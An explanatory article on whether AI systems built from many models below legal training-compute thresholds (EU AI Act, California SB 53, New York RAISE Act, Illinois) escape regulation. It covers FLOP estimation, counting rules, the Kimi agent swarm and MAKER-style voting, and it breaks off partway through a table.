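# AI systems assembled from many models that each fall below a training-compute threshold

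## Compute thresholds and the argument that composite systems escape them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, above which a law places extra duties on the model's developer. The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have written one into law. Lawmakers chose computation because it is easy to count and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Each threshold applies to a single model, but developers also run models in groups, in which several copies of one model or several different models divide a task and combine their results. A group made up entirely of models below every threshold might still do things that none of them could do alone. Whether dangerous systems escape oversight as a result depends on what the laws measure and how much a group adds to the abilities of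 its members.

### Models, instances, agents and composite systems

A model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer passes data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. An instance is one running copy of the trained model. A company can train a model once and then run thousands of instances at once, all with the same parameters but each handling a different request. An agent is an instance that has a task, a memory and tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, and that acts over many steps instead of giving a single answer.

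Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give a compact description of agents at work. They write an agent system as

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

where A is the set of agents, E is the environment they share (files, websites, a simulated game), C is the communication topology, meaning who can send messages to whom, and Ω is the orchestration policy, meaning the rules for dividing the work and combining the results. Each agent has four parts: a reasoning policy, which is usually a language model; a set of possible actions, consisting of calls to tools; a memory; and a decision function that turns the history so far into the next action. The agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, the agent adds both to its history, and the cycle starts again.

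Kim and colleagues call a system with only one agent a single-agent system, even if that agent uses many tools or reviews its own work, because every decision passes through one loop. Two or more agents that pool their work form a composite system, whether they run on one model or several. The agents may work in isolation while a program collects their outputs, or exchange messages as peers. Often an orchestrator, either an agent or an ordinary program, assigns the subtasks and merges the answers.

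The formula also shows that the training compute in such a system is in the agents' models. The environment, the topology and the orchestration policy add none, unless someone trains a model specifically to act as orchestrator. An engineer can therefore change a composite system's abilities by changing how its agents are connected, or by doubling their number, without any additional training.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of such thresholds, say that the field has no agreed line between a model and a system, and they ask regulators to clarify it. They define a model as the parameters and source code, and a system as everything beyond that, including calls to other models. By this definition, a composite system is never a model, however tightly its parts are joined. Lawmakers can draw the line elsewhere, and the EU has its own rules.

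### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, named after the number format computers use for fractions. The EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s refers to a chip's speed in operations per second, not to a total.

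For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the total from two numbers that every developer knows:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the token passes through the model. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the parameter count in the formula should be the number used, not the total.

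Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU threshold of 10^25 and far below the American ones of 10^26. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total rises to 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but below California's, so whether a model is "sub-threshold" depends on the law. To reach 10^26 on those 15 trillion tokens, a developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

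The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and describes this as typical for a model of one billion parameters trained on large datasets. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's experts examined eight sample models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and found that their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Models of that size fall below the EU's higher threshold by a factor of 15 or more.

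Outsiders can make the same estimate from hardware. Heim and Koessler use the example of the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about a thousand chips running for a year, and 10^26 takes ten thousand. Real training runs fall short of peak speed, so they need more chips or more time.

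Running a trained model also takes computation, known as inference compute. None of the thresholds below counts the compute used to answer users' requests, however many instances a company runs.

### The thresholds in law

The lowest threshold is in the EU's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to belong to a more strictly regulated class, general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* still has this rule in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into downstream systems, according to the definition reprinted beside artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The provider of a model with systemic risk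 must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission restated these duties in its 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reposted.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a provider whose model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

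California's threshold is ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later training on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or on rewards (reinforcement learning).

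Anyone who trains such a model must publish a basic transparency report when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. "Large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which roughly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. Most of the requirements therefore apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models were above the compute threshold. The law mainly produces information,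 and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that later policy can draw on.

New York has adopted the same threshold, but its law is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. The rewritten act repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers will have to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

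Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose definition also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out a new requirement that large developers pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 2028. California's legislators had considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped them in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

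The 10^26 figure appeared earlier in a federal measure, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about models above that threshold, report how they protected the models' parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. As Heim and Koessler note, it also had a reporting rule for large computing clusters, based on how many operations they could perform per second. That rule did not depend on any one model. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

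### Heim and Koessler's case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that more training compute goes with lower loss, which is the model's average error in predicting data. Researchers have charted this relationship in scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, since people can misuse a more capable model for worse purposes and will rely on it more. Each of these relationships is loose. Some abilities appear to arrive in jumps, performance on a few tasks has got worse with scale, and risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

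The case for a training-compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer can easily estimate training compute from the planned size of the model and its data before the run starts, and so can put security in place in time. A cloud company can confirm the figure from records of chip use without seeing the model's design or data, whereas a test of capabilities needs access to the model. Cost also rises in proportion to compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a threshold in this range spares universities and small firms.

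From these properties they conclude that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards each of those models needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they create. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take the same view in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They would use compute to select models and tested capabilities to trigger safeguards. Risk estimates would play a supporting role, because risk is what matters but nobody can yet estimate it reliably.

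Some false alarms are acceptable in a filter of this kind, because a harmless model above the threshold will pass its evaluations. But a dangerous model below the threshold can go undetected, because nobody is required to evaluate it. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they discuss lowering thresholds as algorithms become more efficient. They are less worried about deliberate evasion, arguing that a developer who cuts training compute to stay below the threshold will end up with a less capable and therefore less risky model.

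That reply holds for one model with a given design and training method. A developer might get around the threshold by training several models below it, or training one and running many copies, and having them work together to try to recover the capability lost by training with less compute. If that works, the threshold misses a system it should catch, even though the scaling laws behind it remain true.

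### The argument in four premises

The case against model-based thresholds is easiest to examine as a chain of four premises:

1. The trigger for legal duties is the training compute of one model.
2. A group of models can do what none of its members can do alone.
3. Nobody can read a group's conduct off the conduct of its members.
4. Lawmakers can define a whole composite system and attach duties to it.

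If all four premises are true, current laws do not cover some systems that they should. Testing the individual models would not close that gap, but changing the regulated unit (the thing to which a legal duty attaches) would. Any one of the premises could be false even if the others are true, and the following sections assess each in turn.

The wording of the statutes strongly supports the claim that the trigger is a single model. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to an incident "involving a frontier model", and the framework that a large developer must publish covers only its frontier models. A company with a frontier model could run a thousand agents on a smaller one and leave them out of the framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place obligations only on model developers, while SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom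 vetoed in 2024, would also have covered compute providers and auditors. A firm that assembles a composite system from other developers' models, and trains none itself, has no obligations under either statute.

SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system", and a lawyer might argue that a composite system fits. That reading seems strained, because a frontier model must also be a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the models in a composite system are usually trained separately. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but this power still applies only to models. In a finding in SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models "behind the frontier" may come to pose catastrophic risk and may require additional legislation, but they had weaker single models in mind, or at least wrote only about those.

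According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered smaller models produced by distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs) if the computation cost more than $5 million. It defined a "large developer" by total spending on training frontier models. The 2026 rewrite contains neither rule. Even the original would not have covered a group of small models if none of them was derived from a frontier model.

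For a regulator, the argument matters only if five small models together can match the larger models that the threshold exists to catch, not just outperform one small model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Those estimates concern single models, but they give a sense of scale. If combining models had the effect of a 20-fold increase, a group of models trained with 10^24 FLOP each would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25 and in effect exceed the European threshold, while a group at 10^23 would remain well below it. On these numbers, the concern applies much more to models slightly below a threshold than to very small ones.

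Whether combining models improves performance depends on the task. Kim and colleagues compared groups of agents with single agents under equal computing budgets. The groups ranged from 80.8% better, on financial analysis with a central orchestrator, to 70.0% worse, on step-by-step planning by agents that did not communicate. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which do not generally publish training compute, so some or all of the models may exceed the EU threshold. It also compared each group with a single agent of comparable ability, not with a much larger model. The results show that grouping agents can greatly improve or worsen performance, but they leave open whether groups of sub-threshold models can match a model above the threshold.

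A group of models may be no more capable than its best member and still behave in ways that no member would alone, for instance if agents repeat and amplify each other's mistakes. This premise matters mainly for the choice of remedy. If it is true, lowering the threshold so that developers test more models individually would not be enough, because a developer could test every member carefully and still not know how the assembled system will act.

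The claim that lawmakers can regulate the whole system is the most open to practical objections. A model's parameters are fixed and have an identifiable maker, whereas a composite system may gain and lose models by the hour, run on several companies' computers and have no single owner. SB 53 offers two useful criteria for judging a definition. It directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people can tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on both criteria, and any definition of a composite system would have to do nearly as well.

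### Three kinds of group

Composite systems differ in what they are made of, and the argument does not apply equally to all of them.

One kind of composite system consists of many copies of a single sub-threshold model. The copies have identical parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and running more of them adds inference compute but no training compute. Another kind combines different sub-threshold models, perhaps from different developers. These models may make the same mistakes less often and have complementary strengths. Each also has its own training compute, which raises the question of whether and how to add it up. The argument that composite systems escape the thresholds concerns these two kinds, in which no member triggers the duties.

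The law already covers copies of a model above the threshold through the model's developer, who must report on the model and, in the EU, evaluate it. If those evaluations don't test the model in groups, oversight is weaker but still exists. The law also partly covers a group that combines one frontier model with many small ones. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm.

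The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is covered by the AI Act but falls below the threshold in SB 53, so a group of a hundred copies counts as a group of sub-threshold models only under SB 53. Most experiments on groups of agents use the strongest models available, and their results may not apply to groups of sub-threshold models. A strong model may succeed in a group because it can follow a long plan, notice another agent's error or write a clear instruction, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute may do these things badly or not at all.

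## Counting the compute of a whole system

A single model has one figure for training compute, but there are at least four reasonable ways to count the compute of a composite system, and the results can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Four quantities can be counted when measuring the compute of a multi-model system. The first is the training compute of the largest component, the model that took the most operations to train. The second is the sum of training compute over all the distinct models, counting each model once however many instances of it are running. The third is the additional compute some developers use to train models to work together, for instance by rewarding an orchestrator when its team finishes a task. The fourth is the inference compute of the running system, which rises with every token its agents read or write.

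Suppose a system contains k distinct models. Let C be a model's training compute, N the number of parameters it uses on each token, and T the number of tokens that all its instances have processed. Then:

largest component = max(C₁, …, Cₖ)

summed training compute = C₁ + … + Cₖ

joint training compute = J

inference compute ≈ 2N₁T₁ + … + 2NₖTₖ

If joint training changes the parameters of a component, J is already part of that component's C and should not be added again.

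### Ten models and ten copies

A system of ten different models, each trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, has a total training compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A model with about 22 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act, although each model reaches only a fifth of it. The total is also only a fifth of the American thresholds of 10^26 FLOP, and a developer would need more than fifty such models to exceed them.

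Copying one of these models involves no training, so the summed training compute stays at 2 × 10^24 whether the developer runs ten copies or ten thousand.

| Measure | Ten different models | Ten copies of one model | Does a legal threshold count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest component | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Yes, in the EU, California, New York and Illinois |
| Summed training compute | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | No |
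| Joint training compute | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer | In the EU, California and New York, as part of the model it changes |
| Inference compute | Grows with use | Grows with use | No, except in the EU when it produces non-public training data |

Developers often make several models from one base, so a system's total compute depends on how many times the base is counted. Suppose a company trains a base model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and then fine-tunes ten specialists from it with 10^22 FLOP each. The total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP if the base is counted for every specialist, and 2.1 × 10^24 if it is counted once. Only the first total is above the European threshold, so whoever writes the rule has to choose between the two methods.

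The sum is also harder to trust as a guide to ability, because the scaling laws behind the thresholds describe single models. They give no reason to expect ten models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP to perform like one model of 2 × 10^25. A developer could also push the sum over a threshold by adding a model that contributes nothing to the system's ability.

### What the EU includes in a model's total

The AI Act only outlines a rule for counting compute, in Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles. Cumulative training compute includes the compute used for methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training (the first, large training run), synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training material) and fine-tuning.

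The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the details. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, so the Commission may have reissued them. Mayer Brown describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion for a general-purpose model and mentions no change to the counting rules.

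As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes some inference compute. If a developer uses a model to generate training data and does not publish the data, the compute used to generate it counts, including the compute for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The amounts are usually modest. A teacher model with 32 billion active parameters (those used on each token) needs about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the output, producing a trillion usable tokens takes about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

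Several other costs stay out of the total:

- the compute that trained a larger "parent" model, when a developer distils a smaller model from it;
- the compute that trained auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during reinforcement learning;
- tests and red-teaming that do not improve the model;
- exploratory research from which only the staff learn;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

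Because the count excludes parent models, a company could build a composite system from ten small specialists distilled from one frontier model, and the frontier model's training compute would not count towards any of them.

A different rule applies to merged models. When a developer merges or averages the parameters of existing models, or starts training from existing parameters, the compute that trained those parameters counts towards the new model. If a developer could average the ten models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP into one, the result would total 2 × 10^25 FLOP and would be presumed to pose systemic risk. If the same ten models stay separate and send each other messages, each keeps its own total and none exceeds the threshold. The merged model might well perform worse than the ten working together, since averaging models with unrelated training histories tends to ruin them. Developers therefore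 usually merge variants of a common base, and the guidelines do not explain whether to count that base's compute once or several times.

The annex has no rule for adding up the compute of models that merely run side by side, because the Act applies its 10^25 threshold to a model rather than a system. The Act does not define "AI agent", but according to the European Commission, an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and constitute an AI system. Ten agents exchanging messages are therefore one or more systems built on models.

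The providers of the models in the example would still have duties under European law. Each model was trained with well over 10^23 FLOP, so if it generates text and has the usual range of abilities, its provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. The providers avoid the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

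### Joint training and the American rules

The European Commission regards a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run to the end of its use. Any later development by the same provider adds to the model's training compute, even after release. If a company trains its model to act as an orchestrator, that training counts too, and the company must keep checking whether the total crosses 10^25 FLOP.

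Deciding which compute counts as joint training is harder. When a developer trains an orchestrator on whole tasks, the sub-agents also run, and they may perform most of the operations even if training leaves their parameters unchanged. The Commission's general rule appears to cover those operations because they helped improve the orchestrator. The exclusion for auxiliary models covers only the compute used to train them. But the guidelines do not mention sub-agents, and a provider could argue for a narrower count.

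A different rule applies if another company does the training. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, that is about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

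The one-third rule seems to leave a gap just below the European threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another uses 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to turn it into an orchestrator. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the modification used less than a third of the original compute, so the second company would not normally become a provider, and the first company did not make the modification. The Commission calls the criterion indicative and could decide a particular case differently.

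California's SB 53 has a shorter rule, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that trains its own model as an orchestrator therefore has to include the compute used for that training. New York's near-identical definition has the same effect. California's definition contains no rule on synthetic data, discarded samples or merged parameters. None of the three American laws adds up the training compute of separate models.

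### Why inference compute does not fit a training threshold

Running a model takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. A model with 32 billion active parameters therefore uses about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so 10^25 FLOP is enough to run it for about 160 trillion tokens.

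This is an upper limit on the tokens needed. For each new token, the model also performs an operation called attention, which compares the token with the earlier text in its context and takes more compute as that text gets longer. Agents accumulate long histories of files, web pages and messages, so they use more compute per token than a chatbot answering a short question.

Popular services can reach 10^25 FLOP of inference compute in days. Epoch AI reports that Google was handling 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. If a model with 32 billion active parameters handled all of that traffic, it would reach this total in about 36 hours. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At that rate, and with a model of the same size, they would reach it in under three months.

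Both totals are in FLOP, but they aren't comparable with the threshold or with training compute, because training and inference do different things. Training changes the model's parameters, which benefits every instance run afterwards. Inference leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model is no more capable at the last of 160 trillion tokens than at the first. Lawmakers set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP because the most capable models had taken about that much compute to train, and nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous after 10^25 FLOP of use.

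A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and the total stops growing when development ends. Inference compute keeps growing for as long as people use the model, so even a harmless model with enough customers will exceed any fixed threshold. If the law counted inference compute from the date of release, a company might learn that it had crossed the threshold because its product became popular, even though the product had not changed.

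A third problem is that the total counts unrelated work together. A hundred thousand customers asking separate questions may use as much inference compute as one large team of agents working on a single problem, but only the agents' outputs build on one another. Measuring inference compute per task would distinguish the two cases, but a single task uses very little compute compared with a training run.

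### The Kimi agent swarm

The four measures give different results for a product sold by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. Moonshot released the model Kimi K2.5, with a feature called Agent Swarm, on 27 January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 on 20 April. In the swarm, an orchestrator creates sub-agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. If a sub-agent fails or stalls, the orchestrator in K2.6 can give its work to another.

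Moonshot trained the K2.5 orchestrator for this job by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, treats it as the only publicly documented industrial case of its kind. Creating a sub-agent is one of the actions the orchestrator can choose, like running a search. The reward depends partly on a measure called critical steps, which separates real parallel progress from padding, so the orchestrator earns no extra reward for starting sub-agents that do not shorten the work.

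K2.5 could run up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps on a task. K2.6 raises those limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.6*. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* reports that the swarm finishes tasks about 4.5 times faster than a single agent working in sequence. This speedup does not by itself show that the swarm can do anything a single Kimi agent could not do with more time.

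Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it sends each token through only some of its parameters. It has about one trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active on each token. By Moonshot's account, the company trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then continued from those parameters with about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. The formula from the first section gives:

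Kimi K2: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

further training for K2.5: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

total ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Both runs count toward the European total because K2.5 started from K2's parameters. That total is 59% of the EU threshold and about 6% of the American ones.

Using the full trillion parameters instead of the active 32 billion would wrongly reverse the answer, because the formula would give 1.8 × 10^26, which is above every threshold. The European Commission offers the formula only for some dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For other designs, it multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, which depend on the active parameters. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists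 the difficulty of estimating training compute for complex architectures as one of the measure's weaknesses.

Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 almost certainly fall below the 10^26 FLOP thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. At 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP per training token, Moonshot would have had to train on about 520 trillion tokens to reach them.

The European threshold is closer. K2.5 is probably below it, but the estimate of 5.9 × 10^24 leaves out reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation and the extra compute for attention on long texts. The Commission allows providers an error of 30%, which would raise the estimate to 7.6 × 10^24. To reach the threshold through reinforcement learning alone, Moonshot would have had to generate and train on roughly 16 trillion more tokens, about as many as it used to pre-train K2. That seems unlikely for K2.5. It is less certain for K2.6, because Moonshot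 has not disclosed how that model's training data and methods differ from K2.5's, and any additional training counts toward the same total.

If the estimate is right, Kimi's largest component took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The sum over distinct models is the same if every sub-agent runs on Kimi. Joint training added an undisclosed amount. When Moonshot raised the maximum number of sub-agents from 100 to 300, only any further training it did to support the change would count toward a legal threshold.

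The inference compute for one task is small. If each of 4,000 steps processes 26,000 tokens, the length of the shorter of two agent workloads in Epoch AI's calculations, the task takes about 104 million tokens. That is 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP, before counting the compute for attention or any savings from storing earlier results. About 1.5 million such tasks would add up to 10^25 FLOP. A threshold on total inference compute would therefore cover Moonshot because it has many customers, but would miss a single customer who used the largest possible swarm in an attack.

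Moonshot's research preview of claw groups makes it hard to establish even the total training compute. It lets human collaborators and other developers' agents join the swarm, and those agents can run on any model or device. Moonshot may not know the training compute of a model that a customer brings, and the models can change from one task to the next.

Kimi is a useful case partly because the model is strong on its own. In May 2026, Epoch AI ranked K2.6, without a swarm, as the most capable open model on its index of general ability. Its developer had therefore come close to the leading models with one that probably falls below the European threshold, which weakens the threshold for single models as well as for groups. Because Kimi is so capable, the swarm's abilities may not carry over to teams of models trained with a tenth of its compute.

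### Capacity, use and harm

The number of agents that the world's chips can run is growing faster than the chips' raw speed. Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* on 18 November 2026 that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip performs when running models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than raw chip speed suggests. In May, Epoch had used a different method and estimated that the capacity to run a model like Kimi K2.6 was growing 3.4-fold a year.

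The two November figures imply that a unit of computing capacity could support nearly 1.8 times as much agent activity as a year earlier. When a model writes text, chips often spend more time moving data from memory than doing arithmetic, so faster memory allows more agents without a proportional rise in operations per second. Counting FLOP would therefore have underestimated the growth in agents.

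Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents projected hardware could run. They calculate how many chips could be supplied by the high-bandwidth memory expected to ship from 2025 to 2027, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a comparatively cheap Chinese model, the result is about 1.9 billion agents running at once. They do not estimate that model's training compute, so it may not fall below the threshold. The figure is also the maximum the hardware could support, and there may not be enough demand to reach it.

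The main objection to regulating by inference compute is that it measures use rather than danger, and most use is harmless. A company that translates product descriptions all year may use far more compute than a criminal who needs one working piece of malicious software. If a more efficient model halves the compute the criminal needs, the damage is no smaller. A developer can also cut its inference compute by improving its software, without making anybody safer.

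The reply is that the scale of use affects how much harm occurs, even when it does not affect what kind of harm is possible. If each attempt at fraud has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts produce one victim on average, and a million produce a thousand. A defender who can investigate ten suspicious messages a day may be overwhelmed by ten thousand. On this view, training compute is a rough guide to the worst harm a single instance could do, and inference compute is a rough guide to how many attempts are possible.

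The reply is sound for harms that grow with repetition, such as fraud, spam and automated attacks on many computers. It is weak for a harm that requires one difficult step, unless many agents are more likely than one to complete that step. In that case the compute used on one task matters, and the provider's yearly total is still a poor guide to the risk.

European law already allows regulators to consider scale to some extent. When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, it can consider the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use, according to the Commission's text of the recital. Autonomy and scalability could cover a model built to run in swarms, but the number of users would not reflect this, since one person running 300 sub-agents counts as a single user.

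## How dividing work and voting let small models do more

The argument against model-based thresholds depends on groups of models doing things that no member can do alone. The best-understood way they can do this is by correcting errors on long tasks. Suppose a task has s steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task correctly with probability p^s. At p = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 steps, about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps, and practically zero for a million steps.

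In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a jury's majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows, provided that its members judge independently and each is right more than half the time. John von Neumann later asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) puts both ideas in one theory, in which chaining steps together can only reduce reliability, and voting restores it only if each voter is right more than half the time.

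### The three parts of MAKER

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the remedy to large language models (LLMs) in a system called MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

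MAKER divides the puzzle into single moves and gives each move to a separate agent. The agent's prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent answers with one move and the resulting position, and MAKER passes both to the next agent. Models tend to make more mistakes as their context gets longer, so no agent sees any earlier moves. Meyerson and colleagues use the word "agent" loosely, since each instance acts only once and has no tools. They also see such narrow roles as a safety advantage.

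Several agents answer each prompt independently. MAKER counts identical answers and accepts the first one to lead every other by k votes. If k is 3, it accepts a move at 3–0 or 4–1, but not at 3–1.

Before counting a vote, an ordinary program discards any answer that is too long or badly formatted, and MAKER generates another. Meyerson and colleagues set the limit at 750 tokens because the model often reasoned in circles beyond that length. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for shorter ones. The program also checked that each of the 20 disks appeared exactly once in the new position. Long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the moves where voting is most likely to fail.

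### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote goes either to the right answer, with probability p, or to a single wrong one, with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and swap every vote. In the new sequence the wrong answer wins by k. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, which makes it (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, however many votes they contain, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1−p))^k to 1. The probability of settling one step correctly is therefore

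1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

and the probability of completing all s steps without an error is

(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For the 20-disk puzzle and a model that is right 99% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of an error on one step | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
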